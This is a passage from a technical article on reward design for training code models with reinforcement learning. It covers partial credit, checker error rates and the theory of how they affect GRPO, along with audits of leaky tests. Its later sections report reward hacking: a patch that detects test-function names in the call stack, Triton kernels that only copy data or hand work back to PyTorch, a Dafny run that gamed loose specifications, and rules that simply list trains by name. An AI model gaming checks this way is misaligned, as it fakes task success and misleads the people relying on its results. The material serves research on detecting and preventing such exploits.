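One study took 392 tasks on which no rollout passed every test and used DeepSeek-R1 to write a correct solution to each. The researchers then made one small update from the failing rollouts and measured whether the correct solution had become more probable. On most tasks, its probability barely changed. When the group of rollouts also included a rewritten correct solution, the probability clearly increased.

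In updates on one rollout at a time, some failing programs raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it. These effects largely cancelled within a group, which is why the total was so small.

One task is to compute, for each entry of a matrix, the product of all the other entries modulo 12,345. A program that multiplied all the entries into one huge number and then divided by each entry passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program was closer to the efficient solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error. The training update favored the first program, although the second would have taken less work to repair.

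To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failing programs into near misses and dead ends, such as programs whose algorithm is wrong or too slow. Of the 392 tasks, 318 had both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. With other prompts and a second judge model, this share stayed between 29% and 37%. The share of tasks where a dead end had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 22% to 57%.

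The share of passed tests is a noisy guide but not a useless one, since in most tasks the best near miss scored at least as well as the best dead end. The measurements support the claim that updates from failing programs do little to make a correct solution more likely. They are not conclusive, because the probe follows only one correct solution per task and could miss an update that made a different correct program more likely. The researchers also did not retrain without the dead ends, so the cancellation remains an inferred cause of the disappointing final scores.

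### A case where the warm-up worked

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result from a similar two-stage reward in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their tasks come from Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the colored tape they carry. They turned the game into a small programming language that no model had seen. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

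When Sun and colleagues trained a model with a pass-or-fail reward, it did not improve. When they rewarded the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. When they used that reward only as a warm-up and then switched to pass-or-fail, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

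A pass rate below 1% can still be enough to learn from. Each step had 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each. If 0.5% of rollouts passed, about four puzzles per step would have a passing rollout. At 0.01%, there would be one such puzzle about every 13 steps.

The two studies probably got different results because they used different tasks. All 742 training puzzles in the family can be solved with much the same strategy, so a success on one helps with the rest. Contest problems need many different algorithms, and Li and colleagues' models could already solve a good share of them. Neither study varied these factors, so this explanation is an inference. It suggests that when training a circuit model, a warm-up is worth trying if a whole class of designs never passes, but is likely to help little on a mixed set where many already do.

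### Credit for proof obligations

The strongest result in favor of partial credit comes from program verification. Ma and colleagues rewarded models for the weighted share of proof obligations each program satisfied, and compared this with other ways of training the same 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench.

| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
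| Imitation of reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Obligation credit | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The model trained with obligation credit solved 28 more of the 124 code generation tasks than the one trained with pass-or-fail reward, a gap too large to be due to chance in which tasks were tested. However, each reward was tried in only one run, and each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint on those same tasks. Each run also had its own proof specialist, trained with that run's kind of reward, but the specialists can't account for the gap, because obligation credit without a specialist still reached 88.7%.

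Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to groups in which every attempt fails, because only obligation credit can rank those attempts. They don't report how many such groups there were. The model solved two-thirds of the tasks before training, and if every task had been equally hard, all eight attempts would have failed in about one group in 6,000. Tasks vary in difficulty, so a hard minority could have produced many more such groups. But rarity of success can't be the whole explanation, because annotation repair started from almost the same success rate, and there obligation credit gained only two tasks out of 129 over pass-or-fail.

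Partial credit may matter more on SWE-Proof annotation repair, where the model began at 3.1% and reached 68.8%. Nearly all the early signal must have come from partial credit, but the paper reports no pass-or-fail run for comparison. Models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters never got above 3.4% when trained on the same tasks with the same kind of reward, so partial credit alone wasn't enough.

Several other differences might explain why partial credit worked here and not in the contest problems:

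**Fixed obligations.** The obligations are set before the attempt and together cover the whole specification, while tests only sample a program's behavior. A slow algorithm can pass 84% of its tests and still need replacing, whereas a program with one unproved obligation often needs only another invariant. This comparison is an inference with exceptions, such as the scan for sorted arrays that outscored a correct nested loop.

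**The bonus for a full proof.** A verified program scores 3 and an honest partial proof at most 1. Suppose a group has one complete solution and five partial ones with ratios of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. With the bonus, the complete solution gets an advantage of +2.18 and the 0.9 attempt gets −0.05. If the reward is the share of tests passed, they get +1.43 and +1.06, so the update encourages the failing program almost as much as the correct one. Nobody has tested the bonus separately, but Li and colleagues' two-stage run is indirect evidence. It dropped partial credit entirely for its last 512 steps and still only equaled pass-or-fail, so a bonus might stop partial credit from doing harm without making it better than pass-or-fail.

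Over many turns, the model could read which obligations had failed and try again. Among test conversations whose first submission failed, the share that ended in a verified program rose from 38% early in training to 54% late. The pass-or-fail run had the same turns and feedback, so these alone can't explain the gap. They might make partial credit more useful, since the model can learn to complete a half-finished proof. In the contest problems, the model couldn't revise a program after submitting it.

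Under the pass-or-fail reward, a program that cheated by assuming its conclusion scored 0, the same as an honest failure, whereas the obligation reward scored it well below one. The two rewards therefore differ in partial credit, the bonus and the penalties for cheating, and no experiment separates their effects.

### Credit for each output of a circuit

Partial credit can also go to the part of a program that earned it. Candidate C from the earlier examples counts correctly but raises `full` too early. A reward for the whole module applies equally to its correct counting logic and its wrong comparison.

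*QiMeng-SALV* judges each output signal separately:

1. A model writes five designs for each of about 135,000 descriptions.
2. A simulator feeds random inputs to each design and to the reference. An output counts as correct only if it matches every time.
3. The system looks for pairs of designs in which some output is right in one and wrong in the other.
4. It parses both designs and works backwards from that output to find all the code that affects it.
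5. Training makes that code more likely in the better design and less likely in the worse one, and ignores the rest.

Step 5 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers instead of numerical rewards. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β × (B − W))

B is the sum of log(π / π_ref) over the selected tokens of the better design, where π is a token's probability under the model in training and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy. W is the same sum for the worse design. σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts.

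Suppose candidate C is paired with a counter that goes up by two. C's `count` output is right and the other counter's is wrong, so training reinforces C's `always` block and leaves its faulty `assign full` line alone. Correct and faulty code are harder to separate when outputs share logic. Since `full` depends on `count`, the code selected for a wrong `full` includes the counting logic, even if that logic is correct.

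The next table shows pass@1 on RTLLM for different sets of training pairs. Before this stage, the model scored 48.3% on version 1.1 and 50.4% on version 2.0.

| Better design in each pair | Code for its wrong outputs | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | There is none | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Partly correct | Included | 56.0% | 54.7% |
| Partly correct | Left out | 56.6% | 54.1% |
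| Both kinds | Included | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Both kinds | Left out | 62.6% | 62.0% |

Adding partly correct designs without filtering lowered the scores slightly, even though it expanded the original 263,000 pairs by 110,000. The combined set scored highest with filtering, but most of the gain over the starting model came from ordinary training on fully correct designs.

The improvement in the last row also has two possible explanations: the extra designs, and a change in how the model trains on pairs with a fully correct design. Selecting code by output causes this change because training no longer discourages the parts that the worse design got right. The paper has no run that uses the selection on those pairs alone. Filtering made little difference when the partly correct designs were used alone, so the improvement may owe as much to this change as to the extra designs. The evidence is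 also thin. On version 1.1, the rise from 57.4% to 62.6% is about one and a half designs out of 29, and version 2.0 expands the same benchmark, so it is not a fully independent test.

### Updating only the uncertain tokens

Shi and Gao, whose EARL method updates only the most uncertain fifth of each program's tokens, try to focus the update without finding out which part of the circuit is wrong. They measure how unsure the model was when it picked each token, using the entropy

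H = −Σ p log p

where p runs over the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written at that point. H is 0 when the model is certain. In their Verilog samples, over 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.15. These were mostly fixed parts of the grammar, such as `endmodule` and port lists. The uncertain ones tended to be words like `if`, `always` and `posedge`, where the design could go in several directions.

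EARL updates the tokens the model is uncertain about, so it can miss a mistake the model is sure of. If the model confidently writes 14 where the comparison needs 15, EARL skips that token and updates others.

Shi and Gao tested six thresholds:

| Share of tokens left out | VerilogEval-Machine, pass@1 | VerilogEval-Human, pass@1 | RTLLM function, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.7% | 48.8% | 62.0% |
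| 20% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 72.4% |
| 40% | 69.4% | 47.6% | 65.5% |
| 60% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 65.5% |
| 80% (chosen) | 72.9% | 49.6% | 68.9% |
| 90% | 71.0% | 45.6% | 65.5% |

The RTLLM column is weaker support than it looks, because the benchmark has only 29 designs and each is worth 3.4 points. The model solved 18 designs without the mask, 20 at the chosen threshold and 21 with only a fifth of the tokens left out.

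On both VerilogEval sets, masking nothing beats every setting except the chosen 80%. It should do worst if, as Shi and Gao conclude, low thresholds let in too much noise. Scores fall as the mask grows, jump at 80% and fall again, which looks more like variation between training runs than the effect of a threshold. Choosing the threshold on the same benchmarks also favors whichever run was lucky. There is little reason to expect the mask to help until repeated runs at 0% and 80% show that it does.

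### Choosing tasks the model can sometimes solve

Developers can change which tasks the reward applies to instead of changing the reward itself. *Dynamic sampling* skips groups that give no update and generates more to replace them. This keeps the number of useful groups in each batch steady, but the discarded rollouts still use compute.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the waste by predicting how many groups they would need. After filling a batch, their program works out what share of the groups was usable, and keeps the lowest share seen so far. The next round generates

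⌈batch size / usable share⌉

groups, rounded up. If the batch needs 128 groups and the lowest share is one half, the program generates 256 at once. With a fixed number, it might fall slightly short and have to start another full round.

This made CodeV-R1's training 1.25 times faster overall. The speedup was 1.04 times before step 150 and 1.44 times afterwards, when the model had improved and more groups passed completely. The method therefore mostly saved time on tasks that had become too easy. It leaves the contents of each training batch unchanged, so it doesn't help the model learn tasks that it never passes.

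To reach those, a training system can allocate its rollouts unevenly. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives an example in which two questions get eight rollouts each. The model solves one on its second try and would have solved the other on its tenth, so the first has more rollouts than it needs and the second contributes nothing to training. Moving rollouts from the first to the second helps with tasks that need only a few more attempts, but no realistic number is enough for a task with a success rate of one in 10,000.

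*Max Out GRPO Signal* makes the task easier by starting each attempt from part of a reference solution. For a circuit, this could mean supplying the ports and the first `always` block. A controller adjusts the length of the supplied part to keep the success rate p near a target. One half is a natural choice because, without division by the standard deviation, the total positive advantage in a group is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. The method let the model learn from many problems it could not otherwise solve, but it needs a trustworthy reference solution and steers the model toward that solution's approach.

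The most common remedy is to train the model to imitate good solutions before reinforcement learning begins, so that more of its attempts pass. The table gives pass@1 for two Verilog models that both started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

| Model and benchmark | Start | After imitation | After reward or preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV-R1, VerilogEval v2 | 31.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
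| CodeV-R1, RTLLM v1.1 | 32.2% | 57.4% | 72.9% |
| QiMeng-SALV, RTLLM v1.1 | 30.1% | 48.3% | 62.6% |

Imitation gave the larger gain in every row, though on RTLLM the later stage added more than half as much. *ChipMATE* (2026) reports a split similar to CodeV-R1's on VerilogEval v2. Imitation added 19.2 points for its 4-billion-parameter model and 22.0 for its 9-billion-parameter model, while the reinforcement learning stages added between 1.4 and 6.5.

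In Ma and colleagues' comparison, by contrast, imitating reference proofs made the model worse. Two differences probably matter. The Dafny model already solved two-thirds of its tasks, so it had less to gain from examples than the Verilog models, which began at around 30%. The Dafny examples were also finished proofs written in one go, but the test let the model work through failed attempts over many turns. Examples of complete conversations, including the repairs, would match the test better, but Ma and colleagues report no run that used them.

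## Measuring how often the reward is wrong

However a training system combines its checks and chooses its tasks, each update rests on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. Two rates describe how often. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct programs that the checker accepts, and the *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong programs that it accepts. *Youden's index* is the difference between them:

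J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong programs equally often. It is negative if the checker accepts wrong programs more often than correct ones.

CodeV-R1's automatic test bench accepted 99.7% of the reference designs and 35% of the planted errors, so its J is about 0.65. The test benches that DeepSeek-V3 wrote accepted 92.4% of the reference designs and 60% of the planted errors, so their J is about 0.32.

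These rates can't be measured from a training log alone, because it records the verdicts but not whether they were right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the observations available during training are in general not enough to detect the errors the verifier accepts. Measuring the rates therefore requires checking a sample of programs by other means.

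### Testing a checker before training

1. **Run known-good programs.** Use several correct programs per task, including some that work differently from the reference. The share accepted estimates the TPR.
2. **Run planted bugs.** Make mutants of correct programs, as in mutation testing, and confirm with a specific input that each one behaves differently. The share accepted is a first estimate of the FPR. With 100 bugs, an estimate of 35% has a margin of about nine points either way.
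3. **Sample the starting model.** Draw perhaps 16 programs per task and judge each with both the training checker and a stronger one that is too slow for training, such as an equivalence check or a much larger test suite.
4. **Have people read the disagreements** and decide which checker is right. Read a few agreements too, since both checkers can share a mistake.
5. **Calculate the rates for each task as well as overall**, and repeat steps 3 and 4 during training.

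Suppose steps 3 and 4 give this result for 1,000 programs:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (300) | 294 | 6 |
| Wrong (700) | 140 | 560 |

The TPR is 0.98, the FPR is 0.20 and J is 0.78. Of the 434 programs that earn a reward, 140 (32%) are wrong. If the model later gets 900 of 1,000 programs right and the two rates stay the same, 20 of 902 rewarded programs (2%) will be wrong. The share of rewarded programs that are wrong therefore depends on the model as well as the checker, and is a different measure from the FPR.

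The error rates may also change with the model being checked. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a checker that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

### What an audit of real tests found

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for wrong programs that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from Python projects. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 each report, its tests and the start of the real fix, and had it try to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then compared the patches that passed with the real fix on further inputs. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix. One of these patches skipped the new behavior only when it found the names of two test functions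 in the call stack.

The first version of the paper reported 28.6%, and later papers still cite a range of 25 to 28.5% for its two benchmarks. The figure was later revised down because, in three of the 14 flagged tasks, the only "exploit" accepted was actually the real fix, which the model had submitted as an exploit. On the second benchmark, R2E-Gym, the revised count is between two and four of 16 tasks.

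A rate like this depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, it rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. It falls to 21.8% when only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions are counted. The lower number is safer because a patch can differ from the real fix on other inputs and still be valid.

Patches that a model writes when nobody asks it to cheat matter more for ordinary training, so Rajan examined 873 patches from the data used to train another coding model. All had passed their tests, but 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model judged 60 of these to be wrong (6.9% of all 873) and most of the others harmless, for example because only the order of the results differed. No person labeled these cases, and a second model judged more of the patches to be wrong.

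Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a larger share for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They strengthened the tests for about half of its 500 tasks, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The two shares come from different patches and tests, so they don't contradict each other.

Stricter tests also need checking. In Rajan's attempt to repair weak tasks, 65 of 105 model-written tests (61.9%) failed on the real fix. A language model then judged whether the new tests caught the wrong patches. In one run, it rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but executing the tests confirmed only one repair.

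Planted errors and attacks also find different weaknesses. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five of the 40 checkers accepted outputs that they should have rejected. One gave full reward to a table of optima after Rajan replaced every location with "not a number". The attacks had not found any of these five weaknesses.

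### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, January 2026) works out how such error rates affect GRPO. Suppose a share c of a model's rollouts for a task is correct, and the checker errs at random, with the same FPR for every wrong program.

1. A correct rollout earns an average reward of TPR, and a wrong one earns FPR.
2. The average over all rollouts is m = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR, which equals FPR + cJ.
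3. Correct rollouts are therefore (1 − c)J above the average, and wrong ones are cJ below it.
4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, s = √(m(1 − m)). The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is J/s.

Since s is positive, the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, correct programs become more likely. If it is zero, the two kinds have the same average advantage, and only chance moves the model. If it is below zero, training makes wrong programs more likely. With η for the size of the updates, the simplest version of the theory gives the speed at which c changes:

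dc/dt = η × (J/s) × c²(1 − c)²

The last two factors make learning slow when nearly all rollouts are wrong or nearly all are right.

The next table applies step 4 to the two kinds of test bench for a task that the model solves 30% of the time.

| Checker | J | Average advantage, correct | Average advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| CodeV-R1's test bench | 0.65 | +0.91 | −0.39 |
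| DeepSeek-V3's test benches | 0.32 | +0.49 | −0.21 |

On such a task, training would start at about 60% of the full speed with CodeV-R1's test bench and about 32% with DeepSeek-V3's.

These speeds are rough, because a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than the planted ones. For CodeV-R1's J to fall to zero, the test bench would have to accept 99.7% of wrong designs. It is very unlikely to accept that many on average over thousands of circuits, but it easily could on one of them. Random inputs almost never expose the 32-bit comparator that always outputs 0, so if that is the model's usual mistake, J for that task is close to zero.

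Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems. During training, they flipped the tests' verdicts at random, separately for each rollout. They scored the model on 594 other problems using the true verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of those 594 problems before training. Each result is an average of five runs.

| J | FPR | Correct programs rejected | Pass@1 after training |
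|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives also do more harm than false negatives. This is consistent with the formula, because when most attempts are wrong, accepting many of them raises the standard deviation s, which shrinks the gap J/s.

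The title's question is whether errors change only the rate of learning or also its fate, meaning the accuracy it finally reaches. In the theory, any J above zero eventually leads to perfect accuracy. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps with every noisy run still behind. These runs also left out GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With that penalty, the theory predicts that accuracy settles between its starting level and perfection, and closer to the start when J is lower, so errors reduce final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

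### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they chose at random, with a set probability, whether to invert all the test results for its group of 16 rollouts.

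Late in training, the model trained on clean verdicts passed an average of 89.0% of tests on 90 other problems. The result stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, and was two points lower with 30% inverted. The model's best score at any stage of training fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Other papers cite the study for a tolerance of 15%, the figure in an earlier version. Neither 15% nor 20% is a firm limit, because the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

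Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one, so 60% of the signal remains at p = 0.2. Errors on individual rollouts were more harmful. Inverting 10% of single rollouts lowered the best score by 3.6 points, though only two runs support that figure, while inverting 30% of whole groups lowered it by less. An inverted group still separates good programs from bad ones, with the signs reversed, but inverting only a few rollouts in a group mixes good and bad programs together in the ranking.

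In both cases, the error doesn't depend on what the program does. A wrong program that passes once by chance will probably fail the next time, so over many steps these passes don't favor any one mistake. A test suite's errors do depend on the program. The test bench that runs the counter for only ten ticks accepts candidate C, which raises `full` at 14, every time the model writes it. Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled experiments do not model persistent errors of this kind.

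### A wrong program that always passes

Suppose 10% of a model's counters are correct, 30% are candidate C and 60% have errors that the ten-tick test bench catches. The TPR is 1 and the FPR is 30/90, so J is 0.67, slightly higher than for CodeV-R1's test bench. By the rule above, accuracy should rise to 100%.

The rule doesn't apply because it assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of passing. Candidate C always passes, so the update gives it exactly the same advantage as the correct counter. Rad and colleagues' equations still work if "correct" is replaced by "accepted". They also show that, among programs with equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start gradually replaces the others. If the other errors count as a single kind, the share of correct counters rises from 10% to about 12% and then falls toward zero as C takes over. Meanwhile, the rejected programs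 disappear, the FPR rises toward 1 and J falls toward 0.

This is an inference from the theory, which Rad and colleagues did not test on persistent errors. A real model also uses the same weights for every task, so practice on other counters could teach it to wait for 15.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence, although their task was decimal arithmetic instead of code. They trained two models with checkers built to make errors, then measured how many sums the models got right on the first try.

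| Error in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

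Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right with the sampling settings used in training. Random errors lowered accuracy by a few points, and the models soon learned to avoid the format that the checker rejected, but consistent false positives did far more harm.

The two trigger words had such different effects because they came with different kinds of response. A response that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly, but with "python" the model wrote a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the average true advantage of the responses that contain the trigger. Accuracy usually stalled below its normal level when this average was positive, and it collapsed when the average was negative and the trigger was already common.

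The "python" result also shows that J reveals little about persistent errors. That checker never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below zero during training. According to the theory for random errors, accuracy should therefore not have declined, but it fell almost to zero. The initial error rate was also a poor guide to the final result. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models.

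When the checker accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. For code, drawing fresh test inputs for every rollout might have a similar effect. CodeV-R1's 100,000 random inputs would miss a bug tied to one 16-bit value about 22% of the time, so a design with that bug would pass on some attempts and fail on most, but fresh random inputs don't help with the 32-bit comparator.

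The other remedy was to use a perfect checker on some training steps. Using it on one step in ten removed most of the damage from "Certainly" and from near misses, but preventing the collapse from "python" required it on every second step. A circuit model could be trained the same way, with simulation on most steps and an equivalence check on the rest, though nobody has reported trying this.

In one example from code, Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge, a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The model trained with this judge reached a best score of 70.4%, compared with 90.0% when trained with real tests. Its score then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1%. Each result comes from a single run.

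### Training on leaky tests

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) measured how much persistent errors from ordinary tests harm the trained model. Zhang registered the main comparison and its success criterion before collecting the data. All runs trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used tests from MBPP+, an extension of the benchmark with about 105 per task. Zhang then scored every model on 292 other problems with the larger kind of test suite.

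The models trained on the larger suites finished 0.20 points ahead, and the upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points at 95% confidence. Zhang had set 1.5 points in advance as the limit for calling the damage small.

The bound is less reassuring because the training itself improved the models by only about two points on average, and a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that. The paper's counts also imply only 16 rollouts per step, or two tasks, so each task came up about three times in a run, which gave a wrong program little opportunity to displace a correct one. Zhang later ran 800 steps with two other models of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters and again found no growth in false positives, although for one of them the test was too weak to exclude a moderate increase. These results don't show what would happen with larger models, longer programs or many more passes over the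 same tasks.

The errors were easy to see in the training reward, which was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. About 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these under written rules approved by a person, and 47.57% contained wrong code. The uncertainty is large, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster in a few tasks. In the others, the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow, the program followed a different but reasonable convention, or it ran out of time. Under an earlier version of the rules, the share of wrong code was 68.84%. Treating the 105 tests as the truth would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

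The model doesn't seem to have learned these mistakes from training. Their share of the rewarded programs stayed flat, and untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so only programs that failed the extra tests received positive advantage. The flat share is consistent with training reinforcing accepted wrong programs and correct ones equally, but Zhang saw no sign of the most common mistake becoming dominant.

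A small audit before training predicted which tasks would have the most false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra tests. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs in training. In the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% in the other 173. An overall J does not show this difference. It is about 0.8 for the original tests, calculated from the paper's counts with the extra tests as the reference.

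The audit found the same pattern in the two other models, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.70. The audit needs a stronger checker, but only for one round of sampling, so even a slow equivalence check could work. In Zhang's main experiment, 18 of the 250 tasks produced about half of the false positives, so a developer can start the repairs there. In some of those tasks, it is the extra tests that need repair.

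## How models earn the reward without doing the task

The wrong programs that earned rewards in Zhang's leaky-test experiment looked like honest attempts, and training didn't make them more common. In reward hacking, by contrast, the model finds a way to defeat the check by chance, the reward reinforces it, and it appears in more and more rollouts.

A counter that raises `full` at 14 may be a slip or a habit reinforced by a test bench that never counts that far, and one program is seldom enough to tell which. It helps to ask whether the same trick would work on other tasks. A wrong constant in a counter earns a reward on one task, but a program that stops the tests before they finish may earn it on every task with the same test system, so the updates from all those tasks reinforce the same behavior.

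Models don't always find such tricks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning on these problems produced hacking less readily than the researchers had expected. When they used supervised fine-tuning instead, hacking spread across problems much more easily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3.

### Correct outputs without the computation

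iCoder's GPU tasks ask for a *kernel*, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The model writes it in a language called Triton, to do a computation that the machine-learning library PyTorch can already do. In an early trial, Yang and colleagues rewarded a program if its output was numerically correct and it contained a Triton kernel. The model found two easier routes. Some programs left the computation to PyTorch and had a Triton kernel only for show. Others ran a kernel that just copied its input to its output.

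More test inputs would not have helped, because the outputs were right. The task was to do the computation in a particular way, and the reward looked only at the result and at whether a kernel was there. Yang and colleagues added three detectors:

1. One counts the Triton kernels that finish running. Compiling a kernel or warming it up doesn't count.
2. One flags kernels that store the values they loaded unchanged.
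3. One flags computation handed back to PyTorch.

A program caught by any of these checks earns 0, less than the 0.05 for a program that doesn't compile. With a smaller penalty, an exploit could still have scored higher than the other programs in its group. Suppose one program in a group of six uses an exploit, and the other five compile but give wrong results and earn 0.2 each. If the penalty only cut the exploit's reward to 0.5, its advantage would be +2.24, whereas a reward of 0 makes its advantage −2.24.

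The third detector was too broad at first. KernelBench, one of the benchmarks, lets a program replace part of a computation and leave the rest to PyTorch. The detector rejected valid, faster solutions of this kind, so training would have discouraged some of the best programs in a group as strongly as programs that cheat. Yang and colleagues now apply it only to tasks that forbid leaving work to PyTorch. They don't report how many exploits the detectors caught or how many valid programs the broad version rejected, and they ran no full training without the detectors.

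Models can exploit rewards for circuit design in similar ways whenever the reward includes a measurement. Yang and colleagues also had iCoder and two other models search for smaller circuits, scored by the number of elementary cells after synthesis. They excluded designs that kept logic out of the count, for example by putting it in a block that the synthesis tool doesn't open. A test bench can't detect this because the circuit may work correctly and only its reported size is wrong.

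### Loose contracts and leaked answers in Dafny

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan describes a Dafny training run with staged rewards. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only built, and 0 if it did neither or tampered with the specification. The run looked successful, as average reward on validation tasks peaked at 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to five validation problems, logged at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and found three patterns.

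In a problem about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's code returned 0, and Dafny verified it.

In another problem, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function with the complete formula, and the postcondition required the result to equal that function's value. The model called the helper and returned its result. Unlike the first program, this one is correct, but the reward was supposed to teach the model to work out the answer, and copying a function name from the prompt teaches it very little.

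In the third pattern, which came from the partial credit, the model's answers settled on templates that built but often didn't verify. When no program in a group verifies, the update favors those that build, as in the cascade described earlier. Tan calls this a weaker form of reward optimization than the other two.

Validation tasks didn't expose any of this, because they had the same flaws as the training tasks and the same checker scored them. The logs contained two warning signs. The amount of code the model added to each prompt fell sharply early in training, and its answers soon became very similar to those it gave at the end of training.

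Both signs can mislead. Tan measured similarity to the final answer, which must reach 100% at the last checkpoint of any run, so only an early rise is informative, and the measurement covered only five problems. Length is ambiguous too. In a later run with a larger model, better tasks and up to four attempts per problem, answers shrank from about 220 tokens to under 130 while the share of verified programs rose. In the same run, 293 of the 558 logged training conversations that began with a failure ended in empty or nearly empty edits. In those conversations, the model seems to have stopped attempting repairs rather than found an exploit. A sharp drop in length is a good reason to read the programs, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them.

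Tan responded by filtering the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the answer it gave away. Of 2,334 tasks in a wider collection, 1,149 passed. When Tan trained the original model on these, the reward on held-out tasks peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The first run's figure was 0.581, and exploits probably explain part of the gap. But the filter also removed easy tasks, and the sources and answer format had changed, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the 0.581 was false.

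### Changing the names and keeping the logic

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects shortcuts from the model's answer alone. The tasks describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

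The test works like this:

1. The model writes one answer to the original task.
2. The usual checker judges it.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name but leaves colors, lengths and other properties alone.
4. The checker judges the same answer on the renamed task.

A real rule passes both times. A list of names fails the second time because those trains no longer exist.

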